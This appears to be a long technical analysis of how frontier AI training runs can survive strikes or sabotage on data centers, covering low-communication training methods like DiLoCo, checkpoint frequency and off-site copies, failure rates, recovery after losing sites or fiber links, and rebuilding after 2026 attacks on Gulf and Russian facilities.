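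One variant of DiLoCo splits the merge into two parts. The first averages the weights from the end of the previous round while the learners are already training, so they don't wait for it. The second exchanges the newest changes before the next round starts. The learners have to wait for this exchange, but it can take place between pairs of learners or be skipped. If a connection fails, the copies of the model drift a little further apart, whereas in ordinary DiLoCo one broken connection can abort the whole merge.

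The researchers calculated how far apart the copies can drift. Under simplifying assumptions, the average squared distance between them stays below a limit proportional to

F = 1 + ρ₂ ÷ (1 − ρ₁)

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of the disagreement that remain after the background averaging and the blocking exchange. A complete average leaves none (ρ = 0), and no exchange leaves all of it (ρ = 1). For ordinary DiLoCo, F equals 1. With a complete average in the background and no blocking exchange, F is 2, however many learners take part. Doubling the limit sounds acceptable, but the researchers found that this distance did not reliably predict how well the model trained.

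In tests on models with up to roughly a billion weights, the chips spent much more of their time computing than with DiLoCo, and training progress was comparable or almost the same. The method could suit a dispersed run because it has no syncer to destroy, though there is much less evidence for it than for Decoupled DiLoCo.

### The largest runs over the internet

The best-documented decentralized run is Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights. Epoch AI estimates that its training used a trillion tokens and about 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The participants used DiLoCo with 8-bit compression and merged their copies of the model every 100 steps. After every 38 minutes of training, they waited 7 minutes for the merge, so about a sixth of the time went to communication.

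INTELLECT-1 is weak for its size, but Epoch AI rates it about equal to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an ordinary model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computation to train. Its weakness therefore seems to come more from a shortage of computing power than from DiLoCo.

Pluralis's 8-billion-weight Protocol Model and Nous Research's 40-billion-weight Consilience each took between about 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations to train. Unlike DiLoCo, Pluralis places different layers on different machines, so no participant needs enough memory for the whole model, and it compresses the data passed between machines up to a hundredfold.

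By early 2026, the largest model trained over the internet seems to have been Covenant AI's Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights. It uses SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo in which learners send only the most important changes. In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the run was under way on a network about 300 times slower than a leading data center. Lidin and colleagues published a paper on the model in 2026. If the run used as much text as INTELLECT-1, it took about 4 × 10²³ operations, within the range of the earlier projects.

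At the growth rates Epoch AI found, the thousandfold gap in computation between these runs and the frontier would still be about 250-fold in late 2026.

INTELLECT-2 was the largest RL run over the internet that Epoch AI knew of at the end of 2025. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines that generated the model's attempts supplied four times as much computation as those that updated the weights.

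### What a frontier model would need

Low-communication training doesn't free a frontier developer from special connections, because the models are so large. The 72-trillion-weight model in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example has a gradient of 1.15 petabits at 16 bits per weight. If the sites merge every weight once in 24 steps, and each step takes 5 seconds, each site has 120 seconds to send that much data. It therefore needs

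1,152 terabits ÷ 120 seconds = 9.6 terabits per second

or roughly 10 terabits per second, and the same again to receive the merged weights. The table gives the average rate in each direction for other choices.

| How often each weight crosses the link | Bits per weight | Rate per site |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 | 230 terabits per second |
| Every 24 steps | 16 | 9.6 terabits per second |
| Every 24 steps | 4 | 2.4 terabits per second |
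| Every 100 steps | 4 | 0.58 terabits per second |
| Every 500 steps | 4 | 0.12 terabits per second |

Scaling up from Google's cross-country run gives a similar requirement. That run used 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A model with 72 trillion weights is 6,000 times the size of the one Google trained, so it would need 12 to 30 terabits per second if the steps took equally long. Even the requirement in the last line of the table is more than ten times the capacity of a 10-gigabit-per-second business connection. A model with 2 trillion weights, the size of Llama 4 Behemoth, would need only about 0.27 terabits per second with 24 steps between merges and no compression.

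Ten terabits per second is still much easier to arrange than the 6 petabits per second in Epoch AI's synchronous plan. A site would need about a fifth of the capacity of one fiber pair, while the synchronous plan needs about 120 pairs. A company could lease the smaller amount on existing cables, and perhaps a spare connection along another route, without digging new trenches that an outside observer could notice.

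Nobody has shown publicly that DiLoCo works at this size. Google's 12-billion-weight model is about 170 times smaller than Behemoth, and Covenant-72B is about 28 times smaller. The gap in computation is wider, since Google's 5-billion-weight model took about 3 × 10²² operations, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Google also tested Decoupled DiLoCo on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for any one token. Those models had at most 3.8 billion active weights, compared with about 4 trillion for the mixture-of-experts model in Epoch AI's example.

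The trend favors DiLoCo, since its loss penalty shrank as models grew from 35 million weights to 2.4 billion. But a frontier run would extend that trend by a factor of a thousand or more, and a developer that discovered halfway through that the trend no longer held would have wasted months of work on its most expensive model. Google doesn't appear to have announced a Gemini model trained this way. A company that can afford fiber for synchronous training has little reason to take the risk in peacetime.

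A developer could keep DiLoCo in reserve, training synchronously while the fiber between sites works and switching to occasional merges if an attack cuts most of the capacity. Douillard, Feng and colleagues have some evidence that a mid-run switch is possible. In most of their 2023 experiments, they trained the model normally for 24,000 steps before starting DiLoCo, and quality dipped briefly after the switch, then recovered. Those models had at most 400 million weights, so a developer would need to rehearse the switch at full scale before relying on it.

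## Checkpoints and how much training progress a strike can erase

Large training runs break down many times a week even without attacks, so developers save checkpoints often. A developer that also keeps copies at another site may lose only about an hour of computation if a strike destroys the whole training campus.

### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint holds the model's weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data, and the optimizer's state takes up the most space. The usual optimizers for language models, Adam and its variants, keep two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and use them to calculate how far to move the weight at the next step. The weight and its two averages take 4 bytes each, so a checkpoint takes about 12 bytes per weight. A company can run the finished model from a copy one-sixth that size, with 2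 bytes per weight.

Lablup makes software for managing AI clusters. Its report *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of Solar Open, a model with 102 billion weights, on 480 GPUs in 2025. Each checkpoint took up 1,295 gigabytes, or 12.7 bytes per weight.

Meta's system saves the run's position in the training data at every step, since this takes up hardly any space (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*). After a failure, the run can continue without skipping any of the data or training on it twice.

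### Saving while the run continues

The simplest way to save a checkpoint is to stop all the chips until it is in storage. A model with 2 trillion weights has a 24-terabyte checkpoint, which would take ten minutes to write at 40 gigabytes per second, the average speed Lablup measured during saves.

Developers can shorten the pause by saving asynchronously. The chips copy their state into the ordinary memory of their servers and go back to training while the servers write the copy to storage. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) represents the benefit with ω, the fraction of normal speed at which the machine works during a save. A save that lasts *C* minutes wastes (1 − ω) × *C* minutes of work, which ranges from *C* minutes if the machine stops completely (ω = 0) to none if it keeps working at full speed (ω = 1).

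Developers can also restore lost state from other machines' memory. Meta divides a run on 100,000 GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, its group copies the newest state from a healthy group, usually in less than one 20-second training step. Meta's system writes a full checkpoint to storage only every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, in case the whole system has to restart.

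Researchers have tried to save checkpoints even more often. *TierCheck* (2026) combines full checkpoints with smaller ones that record only changes, so a run never has to replay more than 50 steps. *Checkmate* (2025) has the network send a copy of every gradient to a separate machine. Because the old state and the new gradient fully determine the next state, that machine can keep an up-to-date checkpoint without interrupting the training chips.

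Copies in memory protect well against broken machines but poorly against an attack. Meta places its groups in different buildings, so the copies could survive the loss of one building, but the buildings are close together and a strike on the whole campus could destroy every copy. Memory also loses its contents when the power fails, so an attacker who cut the electricity could erase all the copies without damaging a chip. The developer would then have to go back to the last checkpoint in storage.

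### How often to save

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat after each failure. The Young–Daly rule, which Young published in 1974 and Daly refined in 2006, gives the saving interval that best balances the two.

Let *T* be the time between saves, *C* the time each save costs and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the run. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and destroys *T*/2 of work. Since there is one failure in every period *M*, the repeated work takes up a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The total waste is

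*W* = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

The waste is smallest where its derivative is zero:

−*C*/*T*² + 1/(2*M*) = 0, so *T* = √(2*CM*)

Suppose a save takes one minute and the run fails every three hours, or 180 minutes. The best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each waste about 5 percent of the run. Saving every 5 minutes would raise the total waste to 21 percent, and saving every hour would raise it to 18 percent. If each save took only ten seconds, the best interval would fall to about 8 minutes and the total waste to about 4 percent.

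Daly's refinement adds recovery time, which changes the interval only slightly if recovery is short compared with the time between failures. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) cautions that the rule works only if the time between failures is much longer than the time a save takes, and that it assumes both times stay constant.

Real runs follow the rule fairly well. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) found the expected pattern in a different kind of model, with waste falling to a minimum and then rising as the interval between saves grew. Solar Open's training run failed once every 56 hours on average, and each save took 18 to 32 seconds, so the best interval was 45 to 60 minutes. The engineers saved every 81 to 199 minutes, depending on the stage of training. Lablup calculated that total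 waste was 1.82 percent at 81 minutes and 3.22 percent at 199 minutes, against a minimum of 1.72 percent.

For a strike, the worst-case loss matters more than the average. An attacker that knew the checkpoint schedule could strike just before a save and destroy a full interval of work, instead of the average loss of half an interval. With a 19-minute interval, that would erase about 10 more minutes of training than the average.

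### How often large runs fail

Meta's account of training Llama 3 was long the best public record of training failures. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs. Of these, 419 were unexpected, an average of one every 3.1 hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions.

Later figures cover larger runs. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours. For 100,000 GPUs, they give one failure every 18 minutes. The table shows how often each run would need to save a checkpoint if every save took one minute.

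| Run | GPUs | Average time between failures | Best save interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open (2025) | 480 | 56 hours | 82 minutes |
| Llama 3 (2024) | about 16,000 | 3.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| Meta, recurring job (2026) | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 18 minutes |
| Meta, largest scale (2026) | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 6 minutes |

The 18-minute figure is uncertain. Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another, and it implies a failure rate almost three times what their 32,000-GPU job would suggest for a cluster of that size. But the figure is plausible, because Google reported hardware interruptions several times an hour while training Gemini 2.5.

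At this rate the Young–Daly rule no longer works well. Restarting all 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes of training between failures, or 44 percent of the time, regardless of when the developer saves checkpoints. This is why Meta wants healthy groups of GPUs to keep running while a failed group recovers.

Better maintenance can make failures less frequent. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that finds and removes unreliable machines, and reports that better testing of idle machines raised the average time between failures from 9.2 to 16.7 hours. But adding chips makes failures more frequent. If each chip fails equally often, a cluster with ten times as many chips fails ten times as often.

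*Checkmate* estimates that Meta's 30-minute save interval wasted 1.7 million GPU-hours, worth $15 million at cloud prices. That agrees with the Llama 3 record, since 419 failures that each erased an average of 15 minutes of work on 16,384 GPUs add up to the same total.

Even without the threat of strikes, ordinary breakdowns give a developer good reason to save a checkpoint every few minutes or every hour, but much less reason to keep a copy in another city. A broken GPU, server or rack leaves the campus's storage intact, so a developer that plans only for breakdowns could save often and reliably and still lose every checkpoint in one strike.

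### Getting a copy off the campus

Sending a checkpoint elsewhere takes far less bandwidth than training across sites. For a model with 2 trillion weights:

- The checkpoint is 2 trillion × 12 bytes, or 24 terabytes.
- That is 192 terabits.
- At 100 gigabits per second, sending it takes 1,920 seconds, or 32 minutes.

A single GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack has a network port four times as fast as this link. The table lists transfer times for other models and connections.

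| Number of weights | Checkpoint | 10 gigabits per second | 100 gigabits per second | 1 terabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion (Llama 3.1) | 4.9 TB | 65 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 39 seconds |
| 2 trillion (Llama 4 Behemoth) | 24 TB | 5.3 hours | 32 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 72 trillion (Epoch AI's example) | 864 TB | 8 days | 19 hours | 1.9 hours |

A strike can erase more training time than a checkpoint takes to send, because the copy is already out of date when it arrives. If the developer starts sending a new checkpoint as soon as the previous one has arrived, the newest complete copy at the other site is 32 minutes old on arrival and 64 minutes old when the next one replaces it. A strike on the campus would therefore erase between 32 and 64 minutes of work on the 2-trillion-weight model, less than 0.05 percent of a 100-day run.

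Over the same connection, a strike could erase up to 38 hours of training for the 72-trillion-weight model. But a developer that could afford a 10-gigawatt project could easily afford a faster link, and one terabit per second would cut the maximum loss to four hours.

If a run trains at several sites and each holds a full copy of the weights and optimizer state, the developer doesn't need to transfer them separately. The developer still has to store the run's position in the training data somewhere safe, but that takes very little bandwidth. The table compares these arrangements for a strike that destroys one whole site on day 60 of a 100-day run, with 5-second steps and a model of 2 trillion weights.

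| Newest copy that survives | Work lost |
|---|---|
| At a second site that trains synchronously | One step, about 5 seconds |
| At a second site that merges each weight every 24 steps | About 2 minutes of the destroyed site's own work |
| At a storage site, updated continuously over 100 gigabits per second | 32 to 64 minutes |
| At a storage site, updated once a week | Up to a week |
| None | 60 days |

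Copying gradients as *Checkmate* does would also cut the loss to seconds, but the developer would need to send 32 terabits every 5 seconds, or 6.4 terabits per second. Since this would save at most an hour of work, it's hardly worth paying for 64 times the bandwidth.

Almost all the benefit therefore comes from the first off-site copy, and almost any developer could make one. A 24-terabyte checkpoint would fit on a couple of large hard drives, so even a company without a spare network connection could send a copy off-site by car every day. A strike can still delay the developer by months, because a checkpoint can't replace the lost computing capacity.

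### Copies that are too close

One attack can destroy both a checkpoint and its copy if the copy is in the next building or elsewhere in the same cloud region. After Iran's strikes in the Gulf, Amazon could not recover data that customers had stored only in its Bahrain region, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

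A strike can also interrupt a transfer and leave an incomplete checkpoint at the other site, so the calculation above counts only complete copies. The receiving site should keep the previous copy until the new one is complete and confirmed readable. The developer also needs to practice restoring the run from the distant copy, because its software may not be able to load the checkpoint on different hardware.

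Loading takes time too. Solar Open took an average of 33 minutes to load its checkpoint and training data after a restart, even though both were on fast storage at the same site.

### Copies of a damaged model

Copying a checkpoint also copies any errors in it. A faulty chip may produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, a problem called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption, and that Google estimated one case every week or two in Gemini training.

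These errors can affect very few weights and be hard to trace. Salpekar and colleagues describe a case in which 32 neighboring weights, out of 2 trillion, jumped to enormous values. In their 32,000-GPU job, seven servers caused 37 interruptions from numerical errors, and finding the cause took several hours to several days. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes servers that keep running while producing invalid numbers, which would spread into the weights and then into the checkpoints. The software therefore checks every chip's results and stops the run if it finds an invalid number.

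*Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes training a 120-billion-weight model on a single eight-GPU server, argues that the most dangerous failures usually leave a checkpoint that looks normal instead of crashing the run, so engineers keep training from it.

A second site doesn't protect against wrong gradients or damaged checkpoints. In synchronous training, a wrong gradient enters the average and changes the weights at every site in the same step. If checkpoints are copied continuously, a damaged one replaces the good copy at the other site within the hour. The developer can recover only by returning to a checkpoint from before the error, and loses all training progress made since that checkpoint.

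Google now loses less work to such errors because it finds them sooner. On its earlier large runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours, and engineers had to repeat many training steps. During the Gemini 2.5 run, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious results and compared the results of both attempts. It repeated about 0.25 percent of steps, and about 6 percent of those repeats confirmed a hardware error. Google usually removed faulty chips from the run within minutes. Even so, about 4.5 percent of all steps were repeats or returns to earlier checkpoints that engineers made while debugging the model. On a 100-day run, that would be four and a half days of work, far more than a strike would erase if the developer had an hourly copy off site.

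A saboteur could do more damage than a faulty chip by making the errors small enough to escape notice. If the sabotage went undetected for three weeks, the developer would lose three weeks of training and might not be sure when it began. A missile that destroyed the campus would erase an hour of training. At least in terms of lost progress, this supports the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that hackers and insiders can set a project back further than missiles can.

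The developer can prepare by keeping old checkpoints. Saving a 24-terabyte checkpoint every 19 minutes and keeping them all for two weeks would take about 25,000 terabytes of storage. Keeping only one per day would take 336 terabytes, and going back to the last good copy would lose at most one extra day of training. The Solar Open team had room for something similar, since its storage grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mostly because of checkpoints. The accounts that control the run should not have access to the older copies, or an attacker who broke into those accounts could delete them.

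### Data, code and logs

A checkpoint records a position in the training data but doesn't contain the data, and the text alone can take up more space than the checkpoint. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that Ling 2.0, a family of models whose largest member has a trillion weights, used about 20 trillion tokens for the main part of pretraining. At 4 bytes per token, that is 80 terabytes, compared with 12 for a checkpoint of the largest model. Sending the text to another site over a 100-gigabit-per-second link would take less than two hours, and the developer would need to do so only once, before the run starts. Images and video take much more space. A developer that lost its prepared data would have to collect and filter it again, and could not resume the run exactly as it was.

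The run also depends on the training code, its settings and the exact software versions. These files are small, but a copy of the weights is hard to use without them. Reinforcement learning also needs the tasks and the programs that score the model's attempts. For Ling 2.0, these include isolated environments for running the model's code, operating a browser or querying a database.

Logs are easiest to forget because a run can continue without them. Engineers use them to find out when an error began and which checkpoint to trust, so losing them makes a damaged run harder to repair. *Reversible Foundations* describes losing some logs without any attack because its team had never saved them to permanent storage. The team had to reconstruct several failures from records of its working sessions.

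## Continuing a run after losing a data center or its links

The remaining sites can continue a training run from a surviving checkpoint only if the software can work without the lost site. Ordinary synchronous software can do this only after engineers restart it. Meta and Google have built systems that drop failed chips automatically, and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo is designed to keep the rest of the run going without interruption. These systems were all designed for everyday breakdowns, and nobody appears to have published a test in which a whole campus is permanently lost.

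### When a synchronous run loses a site

If a run split across two equal sites loses one of them in the middle of a training step, the chips at the other site still work, but they wait for gradients that never arrive.

Standard communication software fixes the list of participating chips at the start of a run, so if any are lost, engineers must restart the whole job with a new list. Salpekar and colleagues timed the stages of a restart on Meta's clusters. Reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Finding replacement chips could take five minutes unless the company kept spares ready, and the first step after a restart could take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. Even a 10-minute restart would hardly matter after a single strike.

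The developer must then fit the run onto fewer chips. If half the chips are lost, it can keep the batch the same size, which doubles the time each step takes but leaves the training otherwise unchanged. Or it can halve the batch, which keeps the steps short but makes each gradient noisier. For smaller batches, Salpekar and colleagues recommend reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, in proportion to the square root of the surviving share of chips. A run that lost half its chips and halved its batch would make adjustments about 71 percent as large.

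Meta's system, which trains a full copy of the model on each of several groups of GPUs, avoids a full restart by dropping any group that stops responding for 60 seconds. The failure may interrupt an exchange halfway, so that only some GPUs have the finished gradient. In each surviving group, a lead GPU therefore checks whether all the others have finished. If they have, the group updates its weights; otherwise, it discards the unfinished gradient and repeats the step. Any group that falls behind copies the newest weights from one that is ahead, so the run loses about one step.

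Salpekar and colleagues tested this on 98,000 GPUs in four neighboring buildings, using 12 groups. After they shut one group down, the others resumed in about three minutes and trained at eleven-twelfths of the original speed. Half of that delay came from two faults that they say they can fix: a bug, and a system for smoothing sudden changes in power use that held up all the chips for 45 seconds. When the missing group returned, the run paused for about another 100 seconds.

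Google used a similar feature, called elasticity, to train Gemini 2.5 in several data centers at once. When chips failed, the software dropped the affected block of chips, or slice, and continued with the rest. Google reports that each interruption delayed the run by tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more, and that the run kept about 97 percent of its speed while a slice recovered. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing. About half of the remaining time went to these adjustments and half to rare cases in which elasticity failed. At that rate, those failures would take up about 3.3 days of a 100-day run. Losing a campus is also much harder to handle than losing a slice.

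### When Decoupled DiLoCo loses a learner

In Decoupled DiLoCo, when a learner stops responding, the syncer gives it a weight of zero in each merge and the other learners keep training. If the learner has been destroyed, the run loses only that learner's last couple of minutes of work.

Each learner trains on its own share of the text, so when one is lost, the developer has to reassign its unused text to the remaining learners. In Meta's system, a failed group normally returns and continues where it stopped, but the same problem would arise if it never returned.

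A repaired or entirely new learner can join later without stopping the run, using a procedure described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*:

1. The new learner connects to the syncer and waits for the next merged piece of the model, which carries a time stamp.
2. It requests the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner, which sends them once it has reached the same time stamp.
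3. While this copy is in transit, the new learner stores every merged piece that the syncer sends out.
4. When the copy arrives, the new learner applies the stored pieces and starts training.

The copy has to arrive within 24 steps, or the other learners must wait for it. For a model with 2 trillion weights trained in 5-second steps, meeting that deadline would take a connection of 1.6 terabits per second. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, the copy would take about half an hour, a pause that a developer could easily accept after a strike.

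### Broken chips and destroyed campuses

Google's researchers also simulated how much useful work very large runs would do while chips kept failing. They assumed each chip fails once a year on average, so a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. The table shows the useful work, called goodput, as a share of computing time.

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips |
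|---|---|---|
| One synchronous run, no elasticity | 72% | 27% |
| One synchronous run with elasticity | 88% | 58% |
| Two learners | 94% | 70% |
| Eight learners | 98% | 88% |
| Sixteen learners | 99% | 93% |

Even with elasticity, every failure in a synchronous run briefly stops all the chips, whereas a failure in a run split among eight learners stops only one-eighth of them. With 1.2 million chips, training that takes 100 days without failures would take 114 days with eight learners and 172 days as one synchronous run.

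The benefit would be smaller today. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a little over 100,000 GPUs, and the simulated gap is only 10 percentage points at 150,000 chips. The assumed failure rate also looks high. Meta's estimate of one failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 GPUs equals one failure per GPU every 3.4 years, and the figures for its 32,000-GPU job equal one every 9.5 years.

A bigger limitation is that the simulated failures are much milder than a strike. They occur at random, and each removes a single slice, which returns after a delay. A missile could remove half of a run's chips at once, along with the servers and storage beside them, and none of it would come back for months. The goodput figures are therefore weak evidence of how a run would cope with the loss of a campus.

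Two smaller experiments come closer. Google's researchers trained a 2-billion-weight model using two learners and the failure rate they assumed for 1.2 million chips. The model averaged 54.4 on text tests and 35.8 on image tests, compared with 55.1 and 36.8 without failures. Salpekar and colleagues trained models on 256 GPUs and removed up to three groups of GPUs at a time for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. At the speed of Meta's large runs, 4,000 steps would take about 22 hours. Accuracy fluctuated but eventually returned to that of an uninterrupted run.

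These results suggest that training algorithms can tolerate a large, lasting loss of chips, since a synchronous run on half the chips is just an ordinary smaller run. The software and services around the run are probably a greater risk, and a developer can test them only by switching off a whole site.

### Cutting the fiber between sites

An attacker could also cut the cables between campuses without striking the campuses themselves. In the 23-site ring that Epoch AI planned, the effect would depend on how many links failed at once.

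Cutting one link turns the ring into a chain that still connects every site. The sites can pass running totals of their gradients from both ends toward the middle, and the middle site can send the finished total back out. Each link carries one whole gradient in each direction, as it did in the ring, and the signal travels no farther. The exchange would therefore still take about 0.22 seconds.

After losing a link between sites, a run can continue only if its software can switch to a new communication pattern. Without a prepared alternative, the run would halt even though the remaining links still connected every site.

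Two cuts split the ring into two parts. If the cuts are on opposite sides, one part has 12 sites and the other has 11. If the sites had equal computing power, a synchronous run could continue on the larger part at about half speed, and after a week it would be about three days behind. A run at only two sites is more exposed, because a single cut separates them unless a second cable follows a different route. Two cables buried along the same highway offer little protection, because one excavator or explosion could cut both.

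The separated parts could also keep training independently and merge their models after repairs. Merging becomes riskier the longer they stay apart, because each copy of the model moves in its own direction. In full, the limit that Koneputugodage and colleagues calculated for the average squared distance between the copies is

2η²σ²*HF*

Here η is the learning rate, σ² measures the noise in the gradients, *H* is the number of steps between merges, and *F* depends on how completely the sites merge. Going from 24 to 1,000 steps between merges raises the limit about 42-fold, so the typical distance between copies could be about 6.5 times as large. There is no limit if the copies never merge.

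The formula doesn't show when merging starts to harm the model, so the best evidence is experimental. The small models in Google's first DiLoCo tests became only slightly worse with 1,000 steps between merges, which would take 83 minutes at 5 seconds per step. A frontier model might tolerate more or fewer steps.

If the links between sites are cut for minutes or perhaps an hour, the developer could reasonably let every site continue and merge the results. After a longer cut, it would be safer to treat one part as the real run and copy its weights to the others. Similarly, in Decoupled DiLoCo, a learner that has been away too long has to take a fresh copy of the model before it can contribute again.

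Meanwhile, the sites on the smaller side could run experiments or generate attempts for reinforcement learning. A developer with a modest backup connection on another route could do better by switching to occasional merges, which would keep all the sites in the same run.

### What all the sites depend on

Training systems have several shared dependencies that could stop every site at once.

The most obvious single point of failure is the program that coordinates the chips. For Gemini 2.5, Google ran all the chips from one program with a view of the whole system, which made faulty machines easier to find. If that program ran only at the destroyed site, the surviving chips would have nothing to direct them until engineers started it elsewhere. Decoupled DiLoCo gives each learner its own controlling program, but they all still rely on one system to allocate the hardware.

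Meta's groups use a small set of servers to agree on which groups are still working. Such services normally need a majority of their servers to stay in contact. With servers at only two sites, losing the site that holds more of them stops the service, and if they are split evenly, neither site has a majority on its own. Placing a few ordinary servers at a third location solves the problem cheaply.

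A run also needs systems for scheduling jobs, storing data and recording logs, which are easy to overlook because they aren't part of the training calculation. Salpekar and colleagues built a tool that imitates a full-size run on ordinary processors, partly to test such systems. It showed that the groups would need 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy, and the engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready. A developer could use a similar tool to rehearse the loss of a site without idling 100,000 GPUs.

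Microsoft says it left out on-site generators, backup batteries and duplicate power feeds for the GPUs at its Fairwater site in Atlanta. It chose a place with very reliable grid power instead, which saved money and let the site open sooner. The company claims 99.99 percent availability, or about 53 minutes of outage a year, for the usual price of 99.9 percent, which allows almost nine hours.

Running the GPUs without backup power is sensible for a company worried about ordinary outages, since an hour without power delays a training run by about an hour. But the availability figure describes normal conditions and is little guide to how the supply would fare under deliberate attack. The GPUs would stop as soon as the grid failed. Microsoft's statement covers only the GPUs, so the storage and network equipment may still have backup power.

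Two sites on the same grid could lose power together. Epoch AI mentions Spain's April 2025 blackout as an example of the effects of grid instability. The sites in its hypothetical plan stretch from Illinois to Georgia, but by its coordinates, four of the 23 power plants form two pairs, with the plants in each pair little more than a kilometer apart. The plan therefore has at most 21 separate locations, and fewer if several of them depend on the same part of the grid.

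The sites also depend on the same people. Automatic recovery sometimes fails, as it did for Gemini 2.5, and engineers then have to diagnose the problem by hand. The engineers who launch and repair large runs often work far from the data centers, so a strike on a campus may not harm them. But if one small team maintains every site through a single login system or office network, losing that access could leave nobody able to restart the run.

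### How long the delay would be

The setback from losing part of a run has three parts:

setback = work lost + restart time + *R* × (1/*f* − 1)

*R* is the number of days the run would need at full speed to finish from the newest surviving copy of the model, and *f* is the surviving share of the run's capacity. The last term is the delay from finishing at reduced speed, as in the earlier ten-site example.

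If a strike destroys one site on day 60 of a 100-day run, *R* is 40. With two equal sites, the last term is 40 days, as before. With eight equal sites, *f* is 7/8 and the last term is 40 × (8/7 − 1), or 5.7 days. The work lost is negligible in both cases.

Restart time can matter more than this suggests. If the software adapts as planned, the pause lasts minutes. But if engineers need a week to get the run working without the lost site, the setback with eight sites grows from 5.7 days to 12.7, more than half of it from the restart. A developer with many sites therefore gets the full benefit of the capacity that should survive only if it has also practiced losing a site.

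The developer could also finish on schedule with less training. In the two-site example, the run would reach day 100 with 80 percent of the planned computation. Frontier training runs have recently grown about fivefold a year, so the reduced run would be as large as one planned about seven weeks earlier. The model would be somewhat weaker, but a government in a close race might prefer it to waiting another 40 days for a better one.

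### Moving chips over from other work

These calculations assume that the developer never replaces what it lost. Most large developers also have chips that serve users, and they could move some of those to the training run. If it takes *D* days to bring the run back to full capacity, and this happens before the run would have ended anyway, the formula becomes

setback = work lost + restart time + *D* × (1 − *f*)

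because on each of those days the run does only a fraction *f* of a normal day's work. The table leaves out the first two terms.

| Equal sites, one destroyed on day 60 | No replacement | Full capacity after 30 days | Full capacity after 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run ends | 30 days | 14 days |
| 2 | 40 days | 15 days | 7 days |
| 4 | 13 days | 7.5 days | 3.5 days |
| 8 | 5.7 days | 3.8 days | 1.8 days |

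Moving chips quickly can reduce the setback from losing a data center as much as adding sites can. A two-site developer that restores its capacity in two weeks is set back about as much as an eight-site developer that never replaces its lost capacity.

The effect on users would depend on the company. A developer might divide its chips equally among training, experiments and serving users, with one run using all the training chips. Replacing one of the run's two sites would then take half of the chips that serve users, while replacing one of eight sites would take an eighth. The developer could take chips from experiments first, because that wouldn't affect customers.

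A learner also needs a cluster large and well connected enough to train a full copy of the model, which rules out small groups of chips near users. The age of the chips matters less. Decoupled DiLoCo worked well in Google's test with two kinds of TPU, although the slowest learners ran 18 percent behind the fastest. Microsoft says it designed Fairwater's network to connect different generations of its AI supercomputers and move work among them.

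Google's researchers also tested adding chips in the middle of a run. They began training a model with 2 billion weights on four learners, then doubled the number of learners for half of the computation. Training time fell by 25 percent, the most the extra chips could have saved, and test scores stayed about the same. When the researchers simulated adding the same chips to a synchronous run, it finished no sooner. The software had to send the model to the new chips before continuing, and each exchange of gradients then took longer because it used connections that weren't reserved for it.

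By the same method, a developer could add more chips than it lost and make up some of the delay. But it would first have to decide how soon to take chips away from customers. With two equal sites, each day it waited would add half a day to the delay, and with eight it would add three hours.

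## Rebuilding after a strike: chips, transformers and power equipment

A developer with no other cluster to move to has to replace what a strike destroyed. Two series of attacks in 2026 give some idea of how long that takes, though neither hit anything like a frontier training campus. In March, Iran struck Amazon's cloud data centers in the Gulf, and in October, Ukraine struck Russian data centers, including two that housed AI training machines. By a rough calculation, rebuilding a one-gigawatt campus would take one to three years, depending mostly on how fast the developer can get power equipment.

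### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

The Iranian strikes of March 1, 2026, hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported that buildings were damaged and equipment lost power. In some places, water used to fight fires caused further damage, according to WTOP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters*.

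Amazon divides its cloud into regions, each with at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers, and the zones in a region are up to 100 kilometers apart. Customers are protected against the loss of one zone if they keep copies in another. The damage in the Gulf went beyond what Amazon had designed for.

| Region | Damage | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | All three zones affected | Amazon can't restore access to one zone and is still repairing the other two |
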